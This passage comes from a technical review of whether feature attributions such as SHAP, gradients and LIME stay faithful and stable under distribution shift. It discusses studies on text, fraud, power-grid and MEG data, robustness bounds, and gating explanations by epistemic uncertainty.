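| X-FACT | 38.2 → 38.2 | 1.64 → 1.58 | 1.16 → 1.14 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 → 73.5 | 2.85 → 1.06 | 2.80 → 1.26 |
| Amazon digital music | 69.3 → 58.2 | 2.71 → 2.52 | 1.31 → 1.16 |
| Amazon pantry | 69.6 → 68.1 | 2.14 → 2.12 | 2.18 → 2.06 |
| Yelp | 60.3 → 61.0 | 2.52 → 2.27 | 2.16 → 2.39 |

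Most of the changes in the ratios are small, and they don't follow changes in accuracy. On digital music, accuracy fell 11 points while the ratios slipped only slightly. On FactCheck, where the model classifies stories as true or as misinformation, accuracy rose a little but the ratios fell sharply, so someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the drop. Comprehensiveness in the middle period was 0.99 times random, which contradicts Zhao and colleagues' statement that scaled attention beat random by a large margin in all settings.

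The study confirms that faithfulness scores don't always fall when accuracy does, and that scaled attention usually does well. It reports only ratios, so it can't confirm that raw scores rise on shifted text. It isn't fully independent, because Chrysostomou and Aletras were among its authors. Zhao and colleagues also concluded that sufficiency is untrustworthy, because second classifiers trained on words with low sufficiency often performed well. The thermometer objection applies to this argument too.

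Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and tested it, unchanged, on four later periods. The detector was an isolation forest, which flags a transaction as unusual if a few random splits of the data are enough to separate it from the rest. More than half of the 376 features had shifted significantly in each period, but statistical tests detected no change in the relationship between features and fraud. The study is therefore a cleaner case of covariate shift than the text studies.

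The faithfulness score was the relative change in the detector's output after replacing the five top-ranked features with their typical training values. It fell from 0.0349 in the first period to 0.0317 in the last, a drop of 9.1%. Replacing random features changed the output far less. In a related comparison with retrained detectors, the score for random features stayed near 0.002 in every period, so subtracting it would hardly alter the trend.

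Ozechi reads this as evidence that explanations become less faithful as data drift, but the later transactions may simply have produced lower scores for any detector. When Ozechi trained a detector on the last period alone, its score was still 5.6% lower there than in the first period, and unfamiliarity cannot explain that decline because the detector had trained on those data. The original detector's score fell 3.5 points more, which at most hints at an effect of shift, and this result comes from one dataset and one attribution method.

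*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* studies explanations of language models' internal activity. It proves that the mismatch between such an explanation and the directions a network actively uses grows at most in proportion to a measurable change in the network's activations. A similar limit for feature attributions would be valuable because it could indicate a possible loss of faithfulness without a removal test.

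The image studies by Poolpol et al., Picard et al. and Zheng et al. expose serious faults in the faithfulness tests, but they all start from ordinary images. The comparisons of ordinary and shifted text use BERT, which is tiny by current standards and classifies text rather than generating it. Their results are a good reason to use a random control with larger models, but they don't show that scaled attention will still outperform the other methods.

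## Is an attribution that stays the same under shift a better one?

Faithfulness is hard to measure on a shifted input, but stability is easy to measure because it requires only two attributions and a way to compare them, without removing any features. This convenience may lead people to treat stability as evidence that an attribution is good.

### Three comparisons under one name

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines separate scores for several kinds of stability, three of which often go by the same name. Let $\phi(f,x)$ be the attribution for model $f$ at input $x$, and let "dist" be any distance between two attributions.

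| What changes | Distance to measure |
|---|---|
| The input, by a little random noise $\delta$ | average of $\text{dist}(\phi(f,x), \phi(f,x+\delta))$ |
| The model, through retraining from $f$ to $f'$ | $\text{dist}(\phi(f,x), \phi(f',x))$ |
| The dataset, from $P$ to $P'$ | dist(average $\phi$ over $P$, average $\phi$ over $P'$) |

They turn each distance $\Delta$ into a score of $1/(1+\Delta)$, so a score of 1 means no change.

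An attribution can be stable in one of these comparisons and unstable in another. With a baseline of 0, thermometer model A gets the scores (1, 0) at the input (1, 1) and (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1), so small input noise barely changes the scores. But retraining can produce model B instead, whose scores at (1, 1) are (0, 1).

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that this problem is unavoidable when different training runs favour different members of a group of correlated features. If some runs produce models that rely more on $x_1$ and others produce models that rely more on $x_2$, a ranking that stays the same across runs must be wrong about some of the models, unless it reports a tie and so fails to rank all the features. Their theorem concerns a feature's average importance over a dataset, not its score for one prediction. In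 their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

Comparing average attributions between datasets can completely hide changes in individual attributions. If half the cases in one dataset have the attribution (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), the average is (½, ½). A dataset in which every case has (½, ½) has the same average. The average can also change while the model's formula stays the same. For the classifier with logit $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, gradient times input gives $x_2$ an average score of 0 if $x_2$ averages 0, and 5 if $x_2$ averages 50.

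### Scoring the difference

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a large change. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the features. If there are $d$ features and feature $i$ moves by $r_i$ places, it equals

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

when there are no ties. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Overlap of top features is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that appear in both lists. Structural similarity, a measure from image processing, compares two heatmaps patch by patch in average brightness, contrast and pattern. It can detect that a bright region has moved, which a simple average over the whole map would miss.

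These measures can give opposite verdicts. Take an attribution of (0.40, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.00) and change it in two ways.

| Change | Euclidean distance | Rank correlation | Overlap of top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the scores 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Multiply every score by 10 | 4.8 | 1 | 100% |

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares SHAP explanations of the same cases across repeated runs. The differences were often small by Euclidean distance, but on one credit dataset the most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons. Rank correlation is also crude when there are very few features. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it on SHAP rankings of two features, where it can only show whether their order has changed.

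Agreement between attributions also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Gradient attributions from retrained copies agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features in 95–99% of comparisons for one type of network, but in about 63% for some others.

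### Stable but wrong, unstable but right

Sengupta and colleagues tested an extreme case of a stable but wrong method, one that gives every input the same explanation. It received the maximum score of 1 for stability over time, but the features it selected were useless for prediction, with an $R^2$ of about 0. Gradient times input scored 0.21 for stability, but its features had an $R^2$ of 0.87.

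Sengupta and colleagues conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They are right that it isn't sufficient, but their own figures make it hard to call it necessary, since the least stable explanation in this comparison was the most useful. (Usefulness for prediction is not faithfulness either.)

A faithful attribution sometimes has to change when the input shifts. Suppose an alarm responds to the higher of two readings, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At (2, 1), only the first reading matters, and the gradient is (1, 0). If the second reading then rises to 5, only the second matters, and the gradient is (0, 1). A method that still returned (1, 0) would be stable, but it would credit the output to the wrong reading.

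Whether a faithful attribution should change also depends on what its scores measure. When $x_2$ went from 1 to 50 in the earlier classifier, gradient times input changed but the gradient of the logit did not, and both were correct.

Sengupta and colleagues call an attribution locally faithful if it changes by at least some fixed multiple of the change in the model's output. They prove that if the output jumps at an input, a locally faithful attribution must jump there too, so it cannot be stable. This definition is too strict for the plain gradient, which can correctly stay the same while the output changes. But the result shows why demanding stability everywhere can conflict with faithfulness. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) likewise concludes that instability can be a failure or a desirable property, depending on its cause.

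*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, because findings that hold up across interpretations are more trustworthy. This is reasonable when the model's computation has stayed the same. If SHAP gives different attributions for the same model and input because it drew different random samples, the difference is sampling error, and reducing it improves the estimate. On a shifted input, though, the computation may well have changed, and comparing the attributions for the original and shifted inputs cannot show whether it did.

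### A guarantee for small changes

How much can a removal-based attribution change when the input moves? Lin and colleagues answer this in their Theorem 1, which complements their bound for two different models. They assume that the model is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, which means that moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance. Then

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\|_2 \;\le\; g \cdot h \cdot \|x-x'\|_2$$

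where $h$ is again $2\sqrt d$ for Shapley values. The factor $g$ depends on how the method fills in removed features:

$$g = \begin{cases} L & \text{for baseline or marginal replacement}\\ L + 2BM & \text{for conditional replacement}\end{cases}$$

Here $B$ is the largest size the output can have, and $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features can change as the known features change.

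The factor $2\sqrt d$ is easy to derive for baseline replacement. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two model outputs. If the input moves by a distance $r$, each output changes by at most $Lr$, so each difference, and therefore each Shapley value, changes by at most $2Lr$. The attribution consists of $d$ Shapley values, so it moves by at most $2\sqrt d\,Lr$.

With 16 features, $L = 1$ and baseline replacement, $g \cdot h = 8$, so the theorem limits the change in the attribution to 0.8 if the input moves by 0.1 and to 40 if it moves by 5. But if the output is a probability, it can't change by more than 1, so each Shapley value can change by at most 2 and the whole attribution by at most $2\sqrt{16} = 8$. The theorem therefore adds nothing to this limit once the input has moved by 1 or more.

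Even the bound of 0.8 is loose, because the scores for a probability add up to a number between −1 and 1. The distance also combines the changes in all the features, so moving each of the 16 features by 0.1 moves the input by 0.4 and raises the bound to 3.2.

Conditional replacement has the extra term $2BM$ because a change in one feature also changes the values that the method fills in for the others. If the features are independent, $M$ is 0. For normally distributed data, Lin and colleagues give a formula for $M$. Suppose two of the 16 features have a correlation of 0.9, the others are independent, and all have variance 1. With $B = 1$, the formula gives $2BM \approx 3.1$, so $g$ rises from 1 to 4.1. At a correlation of 0.99, $g$ is about 11, and at a perfect correlation there is no guarantee. In experiments with synthetic data, conditional attributions changed more than the others when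 the input changed, though far less than these bounds allow.

Robustness does not make an attribution faithful. Lin and colleagues note that a method that multiplies everything by zero would be perfectly robust, and they analyze robustness only for rules that produce meaningful scores.

### Gradients need a smoother model

For gradient-based methods, a limit on how fast the output changes is not enough. The slope itself must also change slowly, so that for some constant $K$

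$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\|_2 \le K\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

The alarm model's output, for example, never changes faster than its input, so $L = 1$, but its slope jumps where the two readings are equal.

| | Input (1.01, 1) | Input (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley values, baseline 0 | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |

The Shapley values barely change because they are computed from differences between outputs, while the gradient reverses. ReLU networks have many borders where the gradient changes abruptly, so no constant $K$ covers all their inputs.

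Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) gave the best-known demonstration of this weakness in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and searched for changes, too small for people to notice, that would alter the attribution but not the predicted label. At each step, they adjusted the pixels in the direction that most increased the difference from the original attribution. One attack moved the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud above it. The attacks worked on plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack.

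Their control experiment is more relevant to shifted inputs than the attacks are, because ordinary sensor noise isn't designed to mislead an explanation. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels. With each of the three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average.

Their explanation is that tiny changes to many pixels add up. Consider a model $S = g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a curved function. When the input changes by a small $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly this fraction of its size:

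$$\frac{(w^\top\delta)\, g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

If each feature moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, then $w^\top\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. With $d$ equal weights whose squares sum to 1, this is $\epsilon\sqrt d$. That is $10\epsilon$ for 100 features, but about $387\epsilon$ for an image with 150,000 pixel values.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient maps are correct both before and after the change, because the network's gradient differs at the two inputs. The difference is still a problem for a doctor who uses a map to choose where to take a biopsy, because a map that holds only for one exact arrangement of pixels is a poor guide to the patient's tissue. But a map that changed less between the two inputs would not necessarily describe the network better.

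Removal-based methods can also be unstable in practice. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that adding noise to handwritten digits hardly changed a network's predicted probabilities but sometimes greatly changed the LIME and occlusion maps. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because a deep network's $L$ can be very large.

### Distorted power signals

Two studies from 2026 measured stability on altered signals. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues trained five networks to recognise disturbances in the voltage of a power grid, such as sags and spikes. They generated the waveforms themselves, so they knew where each disturbance was. They averaged the five networks' occlusion maps and selected the top-ranked positions, taking as many as the disturbance occupied.

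They then distorted the waveforms and measured two overlaps, each as the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Stability is the overlap between the positions selected before and after the distortion. Localisation is the overlap between the selected positions and the actual disturbance. These results cover seven types of disturbance and exclude the other eight, which fill so much of the waveform that almost any map scores well on them.

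| Distortion | Stability | Change in localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker noise (30 dB) | 0.27 | −0.095 |
| Stronger noise (20 dB) | 0.21 | −0.104 |
| Amplitude × 1.05 | 0.49 | +0.004 |
| Amplitude × 0.95 | 0.51 | +0.020 |
| Shift by 4 samples later | 0.70 | −0.019 |
| Shift by 4 samples earlier | 0.73 | −0.004 |

Rescaling the amplitude by 5% replaced about a third of the selected positions, but average localisation stayed about the same. Noise worsened both measures. Localisation on undistorted waveforms was only about 0.30 in the main experiment, so a loss of 0.10 is substantial.

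The rescaling result supports the view that an attribution can change considerably without becoming less accurate about where the disturbance is. However, the low initial overlap of 0.30 weakens this evidence, because more than half of the selected positions lie outside the disturbance, and swapping one wrong position for another does not change the overlap. Localisation also differs from faithfulness, since a network might recognise a sag by its edges alone. For the same reason, the noise result does not show whether the maps became less faithful or the networks started to rely on other parts of the signal.

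### Brain signals that a network reads in two versions

In *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift*, Chien, Mao and colleagues (2026) used magnetic recordings of one person's brain activity while they listened to audiobooks. The networks had to recognise which of 39 speech sounds the person was hearing. The validation and test sets contained the same recordings, standardised with different averages and spreads, so the shift came entirely from preprocessing.

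For each recording, they measured how sensitive the correct answer's logit was to the activity in each layer of the network. They then correlated these sensitivities between the two versions.

| Network | Saliency correlation | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.55 | 72.0 | 47.5 |
| Convolutional, instance normalisation | 0.9996 | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| Frequency-based | 0.38 | 43.6 | 15.9 |
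| Frequency-based, instance normalisation | 0.96 | 36.9 | 25.9 |
| MEGConformer (an earlier model) | 0.9999 | 65.7 | 64.1 |

The networks with stable saliency generally lost less accuracy between the two versions, so Chien and colleagues describe saliency stability as closely associated with generalisation.

Instance normalisation probably explains the association. It rescales each channel of every recording to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If two versions of a recording differ only in the offset and scale of each channel, this step removes nearly all of the difference before the network processes the signal. The predictions and saliency would then be similar for both versions, so even a poor saliency method would look stable.

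The study therefore supports treating a large change in saliency as a sign that preprocessing has affected the network, but it provides no evidence that the stable saliency was more faithful. Its saliency scores describe whole layers, not input features, so they are not feature attributions in the usual sense. The normalised frequency-based network had a correlation of 0.96 but a test score of only 25.9, so stability did not guarantee good predictions.

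Chien and colleagues also report that, among the three networks without instance normalisation, those with more stable saliency had higher test scores. That pattern depends on the score of the third network, which combines convolutional and transformer layers and had a saliency correlation of 0.47. Its score is 30.7 in their results table but 4.3 in their text. If 4.3 is correct, the pattern does not hold, because the third network scored lower than the frequency-based network, whose saliency was less stable.

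## Does the shift that spoils confidence also spoil the explanation?

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs labels a photograph of a fox "dog" with 99% confidence. That confidence gives the user no reason to doubt the label. A feature attribution might, because it scores each part of the image. If the highest scores fall on a fence behind the animal, the user has reason to be suspicious.

### The hopeful argument

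This hope has some mathematical support. Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so two inputs with different predictions must have different Shapley values. Two inputs with the same prediction can also have different Shapley values, so an attribution can reveal differences that the prediction does not show.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, use this to monitor models when new data arrive without labels. One of their examples uses the model $f = x_1 + x_2$. In training, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and the new data swap the two ranges. The predictions keep the same distribution, so monitoring them alone would not reveal the shift. For this model, a feature's Shapley value is its value minus its training average, so the average Shapley values move from (0, 0) to (1, −1).

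The attributions do change, but this may not mean the model has become less accurate. If the correct answer is still $x_1 + x_2$, the model is as accurate on the new data as on the old. The attributions show that the data have shifted, which is also clear from looking at the two columns, but not whether the model is now wrong.

Mougan and colleagues also trained a model to predict the product of two independent features, then drew 50,000 new points in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Tests on each feature alone detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the Shapley values did (p below $10^{-147}$). However, a test on the predictions would have caught the shift too, because both features average zero and each Shapley value should therefore be about half of the predicted product.

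These tests need a large batch of new inputs, but the detector in *GAIA* (2023) works on a single image. One version counts the non-zero gradients in a network's internal layers, because unfamiliar images produce far more of them than ordinary ones. The usual measure of a detector is the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. Compared with earlier detectors, this version reduced that share by 23% with a network trained on CIFAR10 and by 45% with one trained on CIFAR100.

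So the gradients behind an attribution can contain a usable signal, but the software finds it by counting over many internal channels, which a person can't do by looking at one heatmap.

### The common-cause reply

The reply to the hopeful argument is that whatever spoils the confidence may spoil the attribution too:

1. A model's confidence and its attributions both come from the same function $f$.
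2. Training constrains $f$ only near the training data.
3. Far from those data, the outputs and slopes of $f$ depend partly on accidents such as the starting weights.
4. Confidence and attributions can therefore both mislead at the same inputs.

Confidence and attributions come from the same function, but one can go wrong without the other. Confidence depends only on the output at the input itself, while an attribution also depends on the slopes there or on the outputs at probes. Suppose a model's logits are all three times too large, so it outputs a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.998 when the correct values are 2 and 0.88. The model is badly overconfident, but every logit gradient is also three times too large, so the ranking of the features is still right.

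The trouble starts when the error in confidence differs from probe to probe. With three features, the Shapley value of feature 1 exceeds that of feature 2 by

$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,3\}) - v(\{2,3\})\bigr]$$

If the two brackets are 0.3 and −0.2, feature 1 leads by 0.05. Suppose the model is overconfident only when two of the three features are missing, and correcting this shrinks the first bracket to 0.1. Feature 2 then leads by 0.05.

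*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that such errors matter. It measures how well calibrated image classifiers and tabular networks are on probes. For the image classifier ResNet50 with pixels set to zero, the worst calibration error across levels of masking was 0.42, where 0 is perfect. Dividing the logits by a different number for each level of masking reduced the worst error to 0.01 without changing the predicted class. Ordinary recalibration, which uses only complete inputs, sometimes increased the worst error, as it did for one vision transformer, from 0.26 to 0.31.

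The correction also improved the attributions. LIME and SHAP scores changed less when the input changed slightly. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features in the corrected ranking and retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking. This retraining test has the same flaw as ROAR, and all the inputs to be explained were ordinary. But the probes were shifted, and poor calibration on them accompanied poor attributions.

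Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation. With 95% probability, the mean squared difference between the actual and ideal scores is at most 4.9 plus twice the worst calibration error. This limit is too loose to help. For Shapley values of a probability, the difference can never exceed 4.

The claim that training constrains $f$ only near its data is roughly true of flexible models, although the architecture and any penalty on large weights also restrict $f$ elsewhere. Even at ordinary inputs, however, the data may not determine the attributions. The three thermometer models, for example, all give the correct output at (1, 1) but have different attributions there. When only the correct rule changes, the outputs become unreliable but the attributions stay as faithful as before.

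| | The data settle the attribution | The data don't settle the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Output reliable | Ordinary input with unrelated features | Thermometers at (1, 1) |
| Output unreliable | Ordinary input after the correct rule has changed | Thermometers at (1, −1) |

The conclusion is therefore true as stated, but it claims only that the two failures can coincide, as they probably do for ReLU networks that extrapolate linearly. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens.

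### Three ways to be misled

The conclusion also uses "mislead" in different senses. Confidence misleads people about how often the model is right. An attribution describes the model, and it can be correct even where the model's behaviour depends on accidents of training. A person can still form a false belief from an attribution in three ways.

The attribution may misdescribe the model, as conditional replacement does when it gives a score to the thermometer that model A ignores. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* reports a controlled experiment in which an explainer fitted to a small network's ordinary internal activity became steadily less faithful as the shift increased. That explainer resembles conditional replacement, which also relies on a second model fitted to ordinary data. It is a poor analogy for the plain gradient,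 which is computed without fitting a second model.

A person may also misread a correct attribution. A user who sees the fox's ears and snout highlighted may conclude that the answer "dog" is sound. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that, in some settings, the heatmaps for out-of-distribution images looked much like those from a model trained on images of that kind, so a user could not tell from the heatmap that the model had not been trained on such images.

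Finally, the attribution may change with variation irrelevant to the question, such as sensor noise. The user then treats one of many possible maps as the explanation, even if each map is faithful at its exact input.

The common-cause argument most directly supports the concern that people will misread an accurate explanation. Where the data didn't constrain the model, the model's behavior is arbitrary, and even a perfect description of it may not look arbitrary. The argument also supports the concern that explanations will misdescribe the model, but mainly when the method uses probes or a second model.

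### When the attribution does expose the mistake

Adebayo and colleagues also provide the best evidence for the hopeful argument. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a photograph of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They then checked whether 15 attribution methods showed this. For 190 images, they used structural similarity, where 1 means identical, to compare the heatmap with one built from the same background without the animal. Average scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. A stricter comparison used a mask that credited only the background. Two methods scored below 0.08 on it, but most of the others scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

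Such a network would probably call a dog in front of a blue sky a bird, perhaps with great confidence. A faithful attribution would highlight the sky, and the user would have good reason to reject the answer. The confidence and the attribution come from the same function here, and only the confidence misleads. (Participants in the study who saw such heatmaps were still unsure whether to reject the model.)

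The attribution exposes the error in this case because the model uses the sky, which a person can see is not part of the bird. Many errors on shifted inputs are different. In the fox photograph, the model uses the right part of the image but has no suitable answer to give. In the classifier with $x_2 = 50$, it uses a legitimate feature but extrapolates from a weight that the data hardly constrained. A faithful attribution looks reasonable in both cases. The hopeful argument therefore holds for visible shortcuts, which a developer can often find on ordinary inputs before any shift, but it is much weaker for extrapolation.

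### Withholding attributions when the model is uncertain

If attributions are least trustworthy where the model lacked data, software could use epistemic uncertainty, which is supposed to measure that lack, to decide when to hide them. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose withholding the attribution when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training. When epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high because the classes overlap, they would show the most similar training example from another class. They would show feature scores only when both kinds of uncertainty are low.

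Their evidence for the rejection rule is thin. One curve shows how many explanations each threshold would reject, but not whether the rejected ones are worse. The rest of the evidence is two examples, the most uncertain sample in a glass dataset and the most uncertain image in a set of handwritten digits. The glass sample was an outlier on the two features that SHAP ranked highest, and the explanation of the digit was useless. These are reasonable illustrations, but two extreme cases can't show that the rule works in general.

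Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the variance of a class's predicted probability across several versions of a model:

$$U(x) = \mathrm{Var}_m\bigl[f_m(x)\bigr]$$

The experiments used four tabular datasets (wine quality, dry beans, rice varieties and proteins in *E. coli*) and five types of model. For a random forest, the versions were its trees. For logistic regression, they were 20 models fitted to resampled data. For a neural network, they were 50 runs with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). The other two models, both gradient-boosting, had no low-compute uncertainty estimate of their own, so a separate random forest provided one.

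#### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to up to 100 test inputs, deleted values, or shuffled features between cases. They also attacked the neural networks with adversarial changes. At each strength of change, they recorded the average uncertainty and the average stability of the attributions, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 if they agree completely. Across strengths, uncertainty and stability were strongly negatively correlated (below −0.6) for almost all combinations of dataset, model and attribution method. The correlations were often weaker for shuffled features and for the small *E. coli* dataset.

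The second experiment compared individual inputs. It divided the test inputs for wine, beans and rice into thirds by uncertainty, took 50 from each third and added noise. SHAP rankings were most stable in the least uncertain third, a little less stable in the middle third and much less stable in the most uncertain third. This held in all three datasets at all three noise levels.

In the third experiment, they mixed ten noise levels to obtain 5,000 cases, counted an attribution as stable if $\tau$ was at least 0.7, and withheld the half with the highest uncertainty. The results below are for a random forest with SHAP. The first column is derived from their published precision and recall.

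| Dataset | Stable before withholding | Stable among those shown | Share of stable attributions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 57% |

The gate removed nearly all the unstable attributions for beans and rice, but more than a quarter of the attributions it still showed for wine were unstable. In every dataset, it also withheld about 40% of the stable attributions. A milder gate withheld fewer of these. For beans, withholding 30% of all attributions kept 85% of the stable ones, and 98.9% of the attributions shown were stable.

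The gate also saves computation. LIME needs 5,000 model evaluations per explanation and the uncertainty estimate needs 50, so withholding half of the explanations reduces total evaluations to 51%. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that software could instead send uncertain inputs to a more computationally intensive attribution method, but these results don't show that such a method would do better on those inputs.

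With a neural network and LIME, the gains were smaller. Withholding half the attributions raised average stability from 0.635 to 0.692 for beans and from 0.751 to 0.811 for rice, but for wine it fell from 0.747 to 0.725. Mikriukov and colleagues call the wine result near-constant, which is fair for so small a change, but the attributions that passed the gate were still slightly less stable on average than the full set.

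#### How much this shows about shift

The study covers many models and methods, but its correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is calculated from averages at only three to seven strengths of disturbance, and stronger disturbance tends to raise uncertainty and lower stability. The strength of the disturbance would itself correlate with instability just as well. The correlation of exactly −1.0 in a test on photographs of tomato leaves with seven noise levels therefore means little. One adversarial attack had only three strengths, so two unrelated quantities would reach the "strong" range one time in six.

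The comparison of thirds is better evidence than the mixed-noise experiment because it measures uncertainty on the clean input and compares inputs at the same noise level. In the mixed-noise experiment, a gate can do well partly by detecting which cases received more noise.

The disturbances are also mostly artificial. None of the experiments uses data from a new hospital, a later year or another kind of customer. Shuffling features between cases breaks the relationships among them, as a broken thermometer would, and the correlations were weakest under shuffling. Results on real shifts could therefore be considerably worse than those on noise.

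Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that low uncertainty identifies faithful attributions. They replaced the one to five top-ranked features with their median training values and measured the squared change in the log-odds, which is the logit in a two-class problem. The change was much larger for inputs with low uncertainty. But those inputs probably lie further from the decision boundary, where the logit is larger in magnitude and replacing features can change it more. For example, if a model's logit is $2x_1$ and the median of $x_1$ is 0, replacing $x_1$ with its median changes the logit by 6 at $x_1 = 3$ and by 0.4 at $x_1 = 0.2$. The squared changes are 36 and 0.16, although the attribution is perfect in both cases. The study compared these groups with randomly chosen inputs, but a random attribution for the same inputs would have been a more useful control.

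A further test retrained the models on data with added columns of pure noise. SHAP assigned more importance to the noise columns when uncertainty was high. These attributions may correctly describe a model that had learned to use the noise, so the result is evidence more about the model's quality than about the attributions' faithfulness.

The evidence that uncertainty predicts unstable rankings under noise is solid on two of the datasets and weaker on a third. It is still an open question whether uncertainty also predicts unfaithful attributions on shifted inputs.

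### What if the uncertainty estimate fails too?

A gate of this kind can fail under the same shift it is meant to guard against, because its uncertainty estimate also comes from models that learned from the training data. If shift makes that estimate too low, the software shows attributions that it should withhold.

The thermometer models show how this can happen. If we treat A, B and C as an ensemble, disagreement among them measures epistemic uncertainty. Three more models trained with the small penalty on large weights would each end up with both weights close to 0.5, whatever their starting point.

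| Ensemble | Input | Outputs | Variance | Attributions, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | (1, −1) | 1, −1, 3 | 2.7 | (1, 0), (0, −1), (2, 1) |
| With penalty | (1, −1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) for all three |
| A, B and C | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, −1) |

The gate works in the top row. With the penalty, the models agree at an input that the data don't constrain, because the penalty pushed them all to the same guess. At (1, 1), the original models agree on the output but disagree completely on the attribution. It therefore makes sense to withhold an attribution when the models disagree strongly, but not to show one just because they agree.

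Random forests supplied much of the evidence for the gate, but their variance across trees may also not rise as inputs move further outside the training range. A tree only compares feature values with thresholds, all of which lie within that range. An input with $x_2 = 50$ therefore follows the same branches as an otherwise identical input with $x_2$ just above the highest threshold, and the trees disagree no more about it. The variance also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. If each tree votes 0 or 1 and a share $p$ votes 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, whether the trees disagree because data are scarce or because the classes overlap.

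Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object more generally that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its known classes is correct, not whether the input is of a familiar kind. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. Using epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because it shrinks as the training set grows, even though an aeroplane is still neither a cat nor a dog. When Li and colleagues gave a simple Bayesian classifier more training images, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

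They also tested 14 image models with several confidence-based scores. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Detection was even worse for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, going undetected. That figure overstates the danger, because SNLI poses the same task with different sentences and the model may have been right to be confident. A gate for attributions only needs to stop the unfamiliar inputs on which the model's behaviour is no longer grounded in what it learned.

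It is not known which uncertainty score would do that best. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on two tasks that people often treat as interchangeable, detecting unfamiliar inputs and finding inputs where the model's error exceeded that of the best possible predictor. On small photographs, each labelled by about fifty people, the two rankings of the methods had a correlation of only 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training set and 0.04 when they resembled it less. A method can therefore do very well on one task and poorly on the other, and neither task tests whether an attribution is faithful.

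### How uncertainty estimates hold up under shift

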